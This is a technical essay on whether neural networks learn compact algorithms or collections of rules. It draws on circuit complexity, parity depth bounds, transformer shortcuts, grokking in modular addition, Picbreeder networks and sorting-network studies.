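The Othello team cites an error rate of 0.01 percent, and the later project measured 0.007 percent on 1,024 games. At 0.01 percent, the network makes 100 errors per million positions, and listing them would take about 1,470 bits if they had no pattern. But the number of bits needed can't grow forever, because the network's 25 million weights take up 800 million bits at 32 bits each, and with a short program to run them they describe everything the network does. Beyond about 540 billion positions, a list of unpatterned errors would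 be longer than that. Othello has far more positions, so the errors can't all be unpatterned, even if they look scattered in a sample.

A few nested loops could generate all 1,036 patterns, because each is a straight run of three or more squares read in one direction. A row of eight squares contains 21 such runs, so the eight rows and eight columns contain 336. The diagonals contain another 182, and each run can be read in two directions, for a total of 1,036. One reader of the Othello study argued that an ordinary program that checks for legal moves also performs a long series of local checks when it runs, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if a network performed them all at once. On this view, a bag of rules counts as an algorithm if a short program can generate it. Othello-GPT's bag might partly qualify, and with eight layers the network may lack the depth to replay up to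 60 moves one after another.

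## Checking whether the network is deep enough for a compact mechanism

We can more easily judge whether a compact mechanism fits into a network if we treat the network as a Boolean circuit, a set of logic gates connected without loops. Each gate takes bits from the inputs or from earlier gates and outputs one bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. An ordinary network has the same structure, with units instead of gates, and its designers choose its depth before training.

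### Small circuits and short descriptions

A small circuit is a short description of the function it computes. We can write a circuit down by listing each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs. For example, nine gates can compute the parity of ten bits. There are 16 types of two-input gate, so each gate's type takes four bits. The possible sources are the ten inputs and the nine gates, so each source takes five bits. The description therefore takes 14 bits per gate, or 126 bits in total, while the truth table takes 1,024 bits.

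For a circuit with s gates, the length of such a description is roughly proportional to s log₂ s. The course notes *lecture 3* state that there are fewer than 2^(3s log₂ s) different circuits with s gates, provided s is larger than the number of inputs.

Claude Shannon used a count of this kind in 1949 to prove that most functions need large circuits. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n bits, which is 2^1,048,576 when n = 20. There are fewer than 2^786,432 circuits with 13,107 gates, so they can compute at most one in 2^262,144 of those functions. Shannon showed that most functions need at least about 2ⁿ/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov showed in 1965 that about 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for every function (lecture notes by Beame and Sabharwal, 2004). The hardest functions therefore need hardly more gates than typical ones. The formula gives about 52,000 gates for 20 inputs but only about 18 for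 the seven inputs of the sampling experiments, so those experiments left little room for a function to have a short description but need a large circuit.

With more inputs they can come apart completely. Consider this definition:

*the first truth table for 20 inputs, in numerical order, that no circuit with 10,000 gates or fewer computes*

Shannon's count guarantees that such a table exists. A short program can find it by going through the tables in order and testing each one against every circuit of up to 10,000 gates. The function therefore has a short description, but by definition it needs a circuit with more than 10,000 gates. The phrase resembles the paradox of the smallest number that twelve words cannot define, but it isn't contradictory, because the search program is not itself a small circuit. The program may have to test 2^400,000 tables, which is far more than a circuit with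 10,000 gates could test.

### Charging for running time

The gap between the two measures comes from running time, which ordinary description length ignores. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, studied a measure called KT that includes it:

KT(x) = min { length of d + t : given d and i, the machine U finds the i-th bit of x within t steps, for every i }

The machine only has to find one requested bit at a time. If it had to print the whole truth table, every function would take at least 2ⁿ steps, which would hide the difference between easy and hard ones. For the parity of n bits, the program is short and each entry takes about n steps, so KT is low. KT is high for the table from the exhaustive search, because running the search takes far too long and storing the answer takes a great many bits.

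Allender and colleagues proved that KT and circuit size are polynomially related: each is at most a fixed power of the other, apart from constants and logarithms. We can write a circuit with m connections in about m log m bits and evaluate it in about m² log m steps. Conversely, we can convert a program that runs for t steps into a circuit of size about t³. *A note on dimensions of polynomial size circuits* concludes from this that a problem has circuits of polynomial size exactly when the KT of its truth tables grows no faster than a power of n.

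This relation describes growth, and we can infer little from it about a single table. The bound on circuit size contains the fourth power of KT, so even ignoring the constants, the theorem allows a function that needs 10,000 gates to have a KT of about 10.

Other ways of counting time don't track circuit size as well. Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time, so a million steps add about 20 to Kt but a million to KT. Allender explains in *Vaughan Jones, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the New Complexity Landscape around Circuit Minimization* that Kt corresponds to the size of circuits with special gates that solve an extremely hard problem in one step. The coding theorems with a time limit mostly use relatives of Kt, so a function with a short description by their measure can still need a large circuit.

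Unlike K, both KT and the size of the smallest circuit are computable in principle, because a program can try every candidate up to a given size, but nobody expects an efficient method. Allender reports that an efficient method for finding the minimum circuit size would also efficiently solve most of the problems whose difficulty public-key cryptography depends on. Anyone who wants to know whether a network could hold a compact mechanism usually has to find one by hand or prove that none exists.

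### Parity with a limited number of levels

KT measures size, and some circuits are small only because they are deep. A chain of nine XOR gates computes the parity of ten bits. Each gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first gate combines bits one and two, the next combines that result with bit three, and so on, so the chain has a depth of nine. If the gates instead combine the bits in pairs and keep combining the results in pairs, the circuit still has nine gates but a depth of only four.

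A circuit with only two levels can have a first level of AND gates, each of which checks that certain inputs are 1 and certain others are 0, and a second level with a single OR gate that outputs 1 if any check succeeds. Gates may have any number of inputs. If an AND gate ignored the third bit, any input that passed its check would still pass with that bit flipped, so the circuit would output 1 for both inputs. But flipping one bit always changes the parity, so one of those outputs would be wrong. Every AND gate must therefore check all ten bits, which means its check succeeds for only one input. Since 512 of the 1,024 inputs have odd parity, the circuit needs 512 AND gates and is a lookup table for half of the inputs. With 20 bits, it would need 524,288 AND gates, while the chain would need 19 gates.

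Adding a few levels can make the circuit much smaller. For 16 bits, the two-level parity circuit needs 32,768 AND gates, while a four-level circuit can use just 40. The four-level circuit splits the bits into four groups of four, computes the parity of each group with eight AND gates and an OR, and then computes the parity of the four results in the same way.

No fixed number of levels is enough as the number of bits grows, however. Miklós Ajtai, and independently Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, proved in the early 1980s that circuits of constant depth can't compute parity with polynomial size. Johan Håstad found nearly the exact cost in 1987. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with k levels needs at least

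2^(c · n^(1/(k−1))) gates

to compute the parity of n bits, where c is a positive number that doesn't depend on n. At two levels the exponent grows in proportion to n, and at three levels it grows with the square root of n. So there is a function with a one-line program for which every shallow circuit of this kind is enormous.

### Units that count

Håstad's bound doesn't apply to neural networks, because their units add up their inputs, which AND and OR gates can't do. One hidden layer of ten threshold units is enough to compute the parity of ten bits, which took 512 AND gates. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum of its inputs reaches a certain limit. All ten units receive the same ten bits, and their limits are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. If the input contains three 1s, the first three units output 1 and the others output 0. The output unit adds these results with alternating signs, which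 gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the correct parity.

ReLU units can do the same. If c is the number of 1s, then

ReLU(c) − 2·ReLU(c − 1) + 2·ReLU(c − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(c − 9)

equals 1 when c is odd and 0 when it is even. This is the two-unit rule network for digit sums with eight more units.

Proving that a given depth is too small is much harder for networks. Researchers have not even ruled out that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve every problem whose solutions can take exponential time to check, though hardly anyone believes they can. Claims that a network is too shallow for a compact mechanism usually rest on a conjecture, or on the failure of one particular mechanism to fit.

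### Carrying in sequence and in parallel

Adding two eight-digit binary numbers shows how a single rule turns into many when there is no time to repeat it. The method taught at school works from right to left. Each column has two digits and possibly a carry from the previous column, and it produces a carry if at least two of these three are 1. Applying this rule eight times in sequence produces all the carries, but the last application can't start until the other seven are done.

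To find the carries at once, look at where each can come from. A column starts a carry if both of its digits are 1. It passes on a carry that arrives if at least one of its digits is 1. So there is a carry out of column 5 if column 5 starts one, or if column 4 starts one and column 5 passes it on, or if column 3 starts one and columns 4 and 5 pass it on, and so on back to column 1. That makes five cases. There is one case for column 1, two for column 2 and eight for column 8, for a total of

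1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 36

In the sum 01111111 + 00000001, the rightmost column starts a carry and the next six columns pass it on. The sequential method needs seven steps to determine that a carry comes out of column 7. The parallel method has one case for this situation and checks it at the same time as the other 35.

All 36 checks follow one template, in which column j starts a carry and every column from j + 1 to i passes it on. Two nested loops over i and j generate them all. An observer who recorded the checks in a trained network might well describe them as a bag of heuristics, because each covers a particular stretch of columns and none looks like addition.

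The mechanisms for parity and for carries differ a lot in their number of parts.

| Mechanism | Parts | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten bits, in a chain | 9 XOR gates | 9 |
| Parity of ten bits, in pairs | 9 XOR gates | 4 |
| Parity of ten bits, by listing the odd inputs | 512 AND gates and an OR | 2 |
| Parity of ten bits, by counting | 10 threshold units and a sum | 2 |
| Eight carries, in sequence | 8 copies of the carry rule | 8 |
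| Eight carries, in parallel | 36 cases, plus gates to prepare and combine them | 3 |

A few lines of code can generate any of these mechanisms, including the one with 512 AND gates. A network without enough depth needs more parts, but its mechanism needs a longer description only if those parts have no common pattern.

The saving from a common pattern grows with the size of the problem. Suppose each rule can require each column to start a carry, require it to pass one on, or place no condition on it. For eight columns, a list of 36 unrelated rules takes about 460 bits, and the code for the two loops could easily be that long. Numbers with 64 binary digits have 2,080 carry cases. Listing that many unrelated rules would take about 211,000 bits, while the code for the loops would stay practically the same length.

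### Uniform circuits

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so adding numbers of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Circuit theorists call a family uniform if a single program, given n, prints the circuit for length n. The parallel adders form a uniform family because the two loops work for any number of columns. Without this requirement, the circuits in a family need not resemble each other, and the circuit for length n could contain the answer to the n-th case of a question that no program can decide, such as whether the n-th program ever stops. Beame and Sabharwal note that families of polynomial size can solve undecidable problems for this reason.

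One reader of the Othello study was drawing on this idea when they said they would count a bag of rules as an algorithm if a short program can generate it.

Strict uniformity can't be used to judge a single trained network, because it is a property of an infinite family of circuits. Any single circuit belongs to some uniform family, since a program could store that circuit and print something trivial for all other input lengths. For a network of fixed size, one has to compare the length of the shortest program that generates its rules with the length of a list of those rules. Such a program exists only in the observer's description. The network stores the result of the loops, with separate weights for each case, and training adjusts those weights one by one. A network might therefore get 35 of the 36 cases right and the last one wrong, an error that is hard to make in the two-loop program.

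### Sixty moves and eight layers

Othello-GPT has to work out the board and then find the legal moves, and depth matters only for working out the board. Once the network has the board, it can simultaneously check all 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, as the parallel adder does with its 36 cases. Working out the board is harder because each move flips discs according to their current colours, which depend on earlier flips, so the obvious program goes through up to 60 updates in order.

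A transformer can't run this program in the obvious way. It processes all the moves of a game together, layer by layer, and at each move a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for that move and the ones before it. Suppose layer 6 finishes working out the board after move 20. Layer 7 is then the first that can use this result to work out the board after move 21, and layer 8, the last layer, is the first that can use the new result for move 22. As another participant in the Othello discussion pointed out, this rules out a single component that handles all the flipping, because it would need its own earlier outputs as inputs. The network has to update each board using still-incomplete information about earlier boards, such as guesses that are usually right.

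The argument is sound for this one program, and it makes the large collection of rules in Othello-GPT much less surprising. It doesn't prove that a collection of rules is the only mechanism that fits. The same participant tried to think of more systematic calculations to write into the weights by hand and didn't come up with much, but said they hadn't thought about it very hard. One possible test is to give a network the board itself instead of the list of moves, which removes the 60 updates. A participant guessed that such a network would learn an exact algorithm.

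### Shortcuts

Sometimes a shallow network can avoid a long sequence of steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies this for finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next input. A light switch is an automaton with two states. The paper calls a network a shortcut if it gives the right state after every input but has far fewer layers than there are inputs.

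Every automaton has a shortcut that works by combining inputs in pairs. For example, suppose a robot on a strip of three squares moves left or right unless a wall stops it. "Right" takes squares 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 3, and "left" takes them to 1, 1 and 2. "Right, then left" can be combined into a single table that takes them to 1, 2 and 2, without knowing where the robot started. A hundred inputs give 50 tables for pairs, then 25 for groups of four, and after seven rounds one table for the whole sequence. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for any automaton if its number of layers is proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs and its width grows with the square of the number of states.

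For many automata, the required depth doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. A single transformer layer can compute parity, because attention can add up all the earlier inputs at once, and the hidden units can then determine whether the total is odd. The robot on a strip needs only two layers, however long the strip is. Liu and colleagues used a theorem that breaks an automaton down into counters and resettable memory cells to show that the depth required for an algebraically "solvable" automaton depends on its number of states and not on the length of the input. An automaton that tracks five objects as they are rearranged in arbitrary ways is not solvable. For such automata, no transformer of constant depth and polynomial width works on long sequences, unless constant-depth threshold circuits are as powerful as circuits of logarithmic depth. Most theorists doubt that they are, but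 nobody has disproved it.

Othello-GPT has enough layers, since combining sixty moves takes only six rounds and the network has eight layers. But each table would have to record what a group of moves does to every possible board. With three possible states for each of 64 squares, that is up to about 3 × 10³⁰ rows, so the general theorem doesn't help with a network that has 25 million weights. The combined effect of several Othello moves may have a much shorter representation, but nobody has found one.

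Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with between one and 16 layers to follow 19 different automata for 100 steps. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 percent of the states right on new sequences. However, training was unstable, and the more complicated automata needed more layers. The networks saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so they can't have relied on memorising whole sequences. Some attention heads in the robot network detected the nearest wall, as in the proof, but the team doesn't claim that the trained networks generally use the mechanisms from the proofs.

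Half of the parity networks' training inputs were 1s. When that proportion was changed, accuracy fell on sequences whose number of 1s had been rare in training. This is what we would expect if the networks count the 1s and have learned separately, for each count, whether it is odd. In 100 random bits, a count above 75 occurs less than once in a million sequences, so training provides practically no examples of it. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every input, did not have this problem. A shortcut may therefore match the step-by-step program on nearly every sequence from the training distribution and still compute a different function.

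### Training data beyond a network's reach

Even if a network is deep enough for an exact mechanism, training may not find it. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated this with graphs in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and the task is to decide for every pair of points whether a path connects them.

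One exact method for finding which points are connected is to multiply tables. Let A be a table with a 1 for every pair of linked points and for every point paired with itself. An entry in A × A × A is positive exactly when a path of at most three links connects the two points. Multiplying three copies of the result covers paths of up to nine links. One attention layer can do one such triple multiplication, so L layers can reach 3^L links. Ye and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer. They also proved that if no weight is negative, the network can't exceed this limit, because it fails on some graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected points, is 3^L + 1 links. In experiments without the restriction on weights, two-layer and three-layer networks were more than 99 percent accurate on pairs within their respective limits of nine and 27 links, but unreliable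 beyond them.

A crude alternative is to call two points connected if both have many links. This works well on typical random graphs but fails badly on a graph made of two separate, densely linked groups.

The team trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points each, they got almost none completely right, although no path in these graphs has more than nine links. Adding layers didn't help.

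The training graphs whose diameter was too large explain this. For the simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues showed that the weights split into a part that multiplies tables and a cruder part that uses the number of links at each point. When the shortest path between two points is longer than 3^L, the multiplying part can't detect the connection. Only the crude part can then raise the score for "connected", so training on such examples strengthens it. Graphs within the limit weaken the crude part, because training penalises it for wrongly connecting separate groups.

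This suggests leaving graphs beyond the network's reach out of the training data. In a one-layer network, doing so raised the multiplying part's share of the squared weights to nearly 100 percent. Standard two-layer transformers trained this way could also handle the two chains. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but leaving out too many graphs did. One-layer networks can reach three links, yet they failed on chains that required three when they were trained only on graphs with a diameter of up to two.

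The proofs depend on simplifying assumptions about the weights and the loss, and the graphs are small. Still, the study separates whether an exact mechanism fits, which depends on the architecture, from whether the network uses it, which depends partly on the training data. The two methods also give different answers for the separate groups, so they compute different functions. In this case, testing the network on well-chosen graphs is enough to tell them apart without inspecting the weights.

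### Written-out steps

These limits all apply to a single pass through the layers. A language model that writes out intermediate steps makes a new pass for each token, and each pass can use the tokens already written. If an Othello model wrote down the whole board after every move, the finished board would be available to the first layer for the next move. Eight layers would then be enough for sixty updates, as long as the model can compute each update in the passes that write one board.

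Liu and colleagues tested this with parity. They trained transformers to write down each state before moving to the next and to pay more attention to recent tokens. These networks learned the step-by-step solution and stayed perfectly accurate on sequences with unusual numbers of 1s and on sequences longer than those in training. Ye and colleagues cite two proofs that written steps increase what transformers can compute, but exclude such steps from their own study to examine the architecture alone. The depth limit applied in full in the single-step arithmetic experiments.

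## Comparing networks that compute the same function in different ways

If a function doesn't determine the mechanism that computes it, networks that compute the same function should sometimes work differently inside. Researchers have studied this closely with modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that number is 113, 60 + 70 gives 17. There are then only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so an experimenter can test a network on all of them and record its whole function.

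### From stored answers to a trigonometric method

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer they had trained on about 30 percent of these sums. The network soon got the training sums right but did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100 percent within a few thousand steps. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

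The networks before and after the jump agree only on the training sums, so they compute different functions. The later network uses the Clock algorithm, the method of adding angles on dials that other teams went on to look for in language models. It gives each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The frequency k is how many turns the hand makes as a number runs from 0 to 113, and αₖ is the strength of that dial. As in the 18 + 4 example, every cosine equals 1 if c is correct.

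A single dial barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. Whatever the dial's frequency, the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or 0.9985. With two dials of equal strength, at frequencies k = 1 and k = 40, the right answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 1.911, so the margin grows from 0.0015 to 0.089. The trained network used a small set of frequencies. Nanda and colleagues located the dials and the trigonometric steps in its weights and confirmed their role by ablation.

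### Clock and Pizza

Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on wrap-around addition use another method, which they named Pizza. Architecture settings could determine which of the two methods a network learned.

The Clock algorithm has to multiply features of the two inputs, as in cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Pizza takes the average of the two positions on the dial instead. The identity

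(cos x + cos y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2)

and its counterpart for sines show that the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. Its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the inputs. The hidden units convert this into approximately the score

|cos(πk(a − b)/113)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer still scores highest, but the first factor can make all the scores very small. For 0 + 56, the two positions are almost opposite each other at k = 1, and the factor is 0.014. At k = 40 the factor is 0.85, so a network that uses both values of k can still compute the sum.

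Whether Clock and Pizza compute the same function depends on what counts as the output. They can give the same highest-scoring answer for all 12,769 sums, but their full lists of 113 scores differ. A tester could tell from the scores alone that Pizza's depend on a − b.

Researchers also disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks trained on this task all carry out one abstract algorithm. The two views are partly compatible, since Clock and Pizza use the same dials and pick the answer in the same way, but combine the inputs differently. The dispute matters little for judging compactness, because either method takes a few lines to write down, while a table of the answers takes 12,769 entries.

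### Cores that grow after grokking

Networks can also look more different than they are. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers on random sequences of four symbols, in which each symbol is followed by either itself or the next one in a fixed cycle. The three sets of weights had almost nothing in common.

To compare the mechanisms, Schiffman searched a network's internal state, which consists of 64 numbers, for directions along which the state varies from input to input and small changes affect the output. The leading directions form the core. The core is sufficient if the network still works when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it reduces accuracy to chance.

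All three networks had a three-dimensional core that passed both tests. The cores were nearly at right angles to each other but held the same information, a similarity that comparing weights directly would have missed. A rule fitted to how each core changes from one symbol to the next reproduced the eigenvalues of the random process to within 0.02.

Schiffman then trained three two-layer transformers on addition with 53 marks, using half of the 2,809 sums. All three grokked after about 800 passes through the training data, and compact cores that were necessary and sufficient formed at the same time. The rule fitted to these cores consisted of rotations, as the Clock algorithm requires, but the networks didn't all use the same frequencies.

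When training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, the networks' cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, even though the networks already gave the right answers. The number of dials approached 26, the most that 53 marks allow, although the task needs only one in principle. Each dial takes up two dimensions, so 26 dials would need 52, close to the measured size.

The cores grew because they became more redundant. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, while the number that had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance rose sharply. When Schiffman copied the networks at epoch 900 and switched off weight decay in the copies, their cores stayed compact. Core sizes measured late in training are approximate, because after epoch 7,000, 30 percent of the measured cores had more than 53 dimensions, the most the method can meaningfully rank.

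Weight decay can produce a larger mechanism because it acts like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose two dials contribute equally to the margin. Using one dial at strength 1 gives a penalty of 1, while using both at strength ½ gives the same margin with a penalty of only ¼ + ¼ = ½. Schiffman gives each dial a value of 1 − cos(2πk/53), which is how well it separates the right answer from the next number. The solution with the smallest penalty uses every dial in proportion to this value, and its penalty is about a tenth of that of the best single dial for the same margin.

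This calculation considers only one wrong answer, the one next to the right answer, and its basic form assumes that the dials don't overlap inthe network. It also assumes that weights can be arbitrarily small. In Musat's theorem linking the smallest weight norm to the shortest program, the allowed weight values are a fixed distance apart, which limits how thinly a computation can be spread.

The inflated core has more parts than the compact one but could have a slightly shorter description. At the optimum, one formula gives the strengths of all 26 dials. Describing a network with only five dials also requires specifying which five it uses, which takes about 16 bits because there are 65,780 possibilities.

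### Two networks that draw the same skull

The redundant parts of the dial networks at least follow a common pattern. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same picture and found much less order in some of them.

The pictures come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network generates each image by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour, so the complete image shows the network's whole function. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parent networks' weights and sometimes added units. One line of breeding ended in an image of a skull.

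Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull on a 256 by 256 pixel grid. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical.

The activity of a hidden unit across all the pixels also forms a picture, so the team could see how each network built up the image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some units correspond to the overall outline, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the pictures don't look symmetric in any of the 12 layers before the output.

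The team also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight controls how wide the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and usually breaks the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of mechanism fractured, because separate parts handle what could be one regularity, and entangled, because changing one feature also disturbs others. They found the same contrast between networks that draw a butterfly and between networks that draw an apple. In the bred apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side.

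The trained network might contain a tidy mechanism spread over combinations of units. To check this, the team viewed each layer along its main directions of variation and changed the weights in random directions. The bred network's skull still varied in recognisable ways, but the trained network's did not. Networks made only of ReLU units also looked disordered after gradient training. These results make it less likely that the disorder appears only because units were examined one at a time.

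The comparison has some weaknesses. The networks match on 65,536 grid points but may differ between them, since each network can draw its picture at any resolution. The main evidence comes from inspecting pictures, and the paper shows selected weight changes, though the team published all of them. More importantly, Picbreeder users repeatedly chose which pictures to breed from, so a network was more likely to leave descendants if changes to its weights altered its picture in appealing ways. The bred networks had thus gone through many rounds of selection for something close to what the weight test measures.

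Tidiness in this sense also differs from having a short description. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed network that draws the skull might have no weight that makes the skull wink. A separate control for the eye is useful for drawing other skulls, but it may lengthen the description of this one.

Kumar and colleagues call their domain a toy one and apply the findings to large models only by analogy. A network trained on one picture has a single example of symmetry to learn from, whereas a language model's training data contains many examples of most regularities. They suggest training on two, four or even trillions of skulls to test whether the symmetry then becomes unified, but haven't done so. They also leave open whether transformer architectures or better regularisation would reduce the disorder.

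Their behavioural evidence from language models is weaker still. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three. These errors show that GPT-3's function was irregular, and separate mechanisms for different objects are one possible cause. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but we can't tell from its correct answers whether it uses one mechanism or several. The work on arithmetic and Othello, which Kumar and colleagues also cite, is more relevant because the researchers looked inside the models.

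### Sorting networks that differ on rare lists

Two networks that compute different functions can appear to compute the same one if the test inputs don't reveal the difference. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort random lists of 16 different whole numbers. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and all of them sorted such lists perfectly.

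Without the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every list (the single-stage networks), and the others sorted almost none (the two-stage networks). With the layer intact, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect on lists longer than 16 items, but the single-stage networks did not.

The two kinds of network differ on short lists as well as long ones. Gatmiry and colleagues found that single-stage networks fail on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55 in scrambled order. Random tests don't reveal this because such lists are so rare. If the numbers could go up to 512, the chance that a random list of 16 is a consecutive run would be about 6 in 10²⁸, and training used only about 250 million lists.

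This also explains the failure on longer lists. Longer lists fill more of the available range, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers shrink, and a list containing every number has only gaps of 1. The two-stage networks do better on these lists, partly because in most of them the first attention layer can handle gaps of 1 on its own, while the second matters more for larger gaps.

The first layer also seems to determine roughly where the second layer attends. When the team forced the first layer to attend to a particular larger number, the second layer usually focused on a number between the current one and that target. At the training length, each attention layer of a two-stage network gives noticeable weight to about 1.5 numbers on average, compared with about 3.6 for the first layer of a single-stage network.

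The mechanism with more stages sorts lists of any length, so it computes the more regular function. But when the task is to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks do better on long lists. The number of stages therefore doesn't reliably predict which network has learned the general rule.

### Damage and further training

If two networks agree on every input, we can still distinguish them by changing the networks and comparing how their answers change. The digit networks from the beginning output 1 when the sum is odd. Removing the table network's unit for 3 and 8 makes one answer wrong, while removing the rule network's first unit makes the answers wrong for all 75 pairs that include an odd digit.

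The two networks also respond differently to further training. Suppose the target for 3 and 8 changes from 1 to 2, and training adjusts only the weights leading to the output. Both networks have the same error on this example. In the table network, only the unit for that pair is active, so one training step changes one answer. In the rule network, the active unit responds to every pair that contains an odd digit, so the same step changes 75 answers. Furman argues for studying programs as well as functions because of this difference, which comes from the gradients that determine how training changes the weights.

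Kumar and colleagues expect fracture in a network to make later learning harder. If a model uses separate parts for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned in calculus won't carry over to physics. Their experiments changing the networks' weights make this plausible for pictures, but they didn't train the skull networks on a new task to measure the effect.

Damage tests are harder to interpret when a mechanism contains spare copies. In an inflated dial network, removing several dials may not change any answers, even though each dial helps compute every sum. Schiffman found a similar problem in six language models, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Removing a core of 7 to 21 dimensions from the model's state at the end of the prompt left the behaviour largely intact, but reversing the state along the same dimensions made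 the models choose the wrong name.

Cores totaling 6 to 51 dimensions at two positions in the sentence were enough to control the answer. Schiffman had to enlarge them to between 16 and 143 dimensions to make them necessary as well. An experimenter would have underestimated what the smaller cores do by only removing parts, and would have missed the redundancy by only testing sufficiency.

### Measuring compactness by the length of a proof

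Researchers can also compare mechanisms by the length of a proof that the network is accurate. Jason Gross and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 with small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Running the network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this proof is long and requires no understanding of the mechanism. A shorter proof has to use some regularity inside the network to cover many inputs at once.

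A table network and a rule network can both compute whether the sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 is odd or even, using a separate input unit for each possible value of each number. The table network has a million entries, one for each pair of numbers. Any entry could be wrong while all the others are right, so proving the table network correct requires checking every entry. The rule network needs only two hidden units. Checking their 4,000 incoming weights shows that the units count how many of the two numbers are odd, and three more checks cover the possible counts of 0, 1 and 2. Proving the rule network correct therefore takes 4,003 checks instead of a million.

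For addition with 113 marks, testing every sum takes 12,769 runs. If we can prove that the scores depend only on the wrapped-around sum of the two inputs, 113 cases are enough. Real weights only approximate perfect dials, so the proof must also bound how much the deviations change the scores. In the example with two dials, the margin is 0.089, so a proof that the deviations shift no score by more than about 0.044 is enough.

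Such limits can be hard to prove even if the network works well. Suppose 50 small deviations each change a score by up to 0.1. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically add up to less than 1. A short proof that ignores their details must allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 5. So if no short proof is found, the network may have no compact mechanism, or it may have one surrounded by noise. Chun Hei Yip, Gross and colleagues later extended the approach to the hidden layer of modular addition networks that use the Pizza method.

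A network with more parts doesn't always need a longer proof. With 53 marks and all 26 dials at equal strength, a single trigonometric identity shows that the right answer scores 26 and every wrong answer scores exactly −½. With only a few dials, the wrong answers have different scores, so the proof must also establish which is highest. The network with the most dials could therefore have the simplest proof, if its dials are accurate enough.

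### What training selects

In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed that grokking results from differences in efficiency between competing subnetworks. A subnetwork is efficient if it gives the right answers high scores with small weights. Memorizing answers requires larger weights as the training set grows, while a general method needs about the same weights regardless of the number of examples. The general method takes longer to learn, but with enough data it is more efficient, and weight decay gradually moves the network towards it.

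This explains why training favours a general method over a table of the training answers, but the two compute different functions. Among mechanisms that get every sum right, efficiency in Varma's sense need not favour few parts, and in Schiffman's networks it favours using every available dial.

Redundancy may help networks learn the general method. Schiffman's model predicts that the delay before grokking is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay and, for large dials, to the number of marks. Experiments with 12 random starts per setting fit both predictions well. More marks allow more dials, and each one adds to the margin. With 17 marks or fewer, no network grokked within 50,000 steps.

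A larger dial also provides more training examples, which could have explained the speed-up. Schiffman tested this by increasing the number of examples for a dial with 31 marks, either by adding separate copies of the task or by giving each number several names. The delay stayed close to the prediction for 31 marks. This supports the idea that the delay depends on the number of equivalent ways to compute the sum, a little like how a function can have a large volume because many arrangements produce it.

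Factors other than weight decay also influence which mechanism a network learns. In the sorting experiment, every network had the same data and architecture, and the random starting weights determined the mechanism. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer the outcome by changing the relative size of the starting weights in different layers. Training barely penalized the single-stage networks for their weakness on lists with many small gaps, because the data contained almost no such lists. In the graph networks that Ye and colleagues studied, removing training examples beyond the network's capacity led the network to learn an exact method.

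Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning mattered for the skull. Its ancestors acquired left-right symmetry between the 20th and 36th steps of breeding, long before any of them looked like a skull, and all later features built on that symmetry. Gradient descent worked directly toward the finished picture, with no separate stage for learning symmetry. The team suspects that language models face a similar problem because they learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time.

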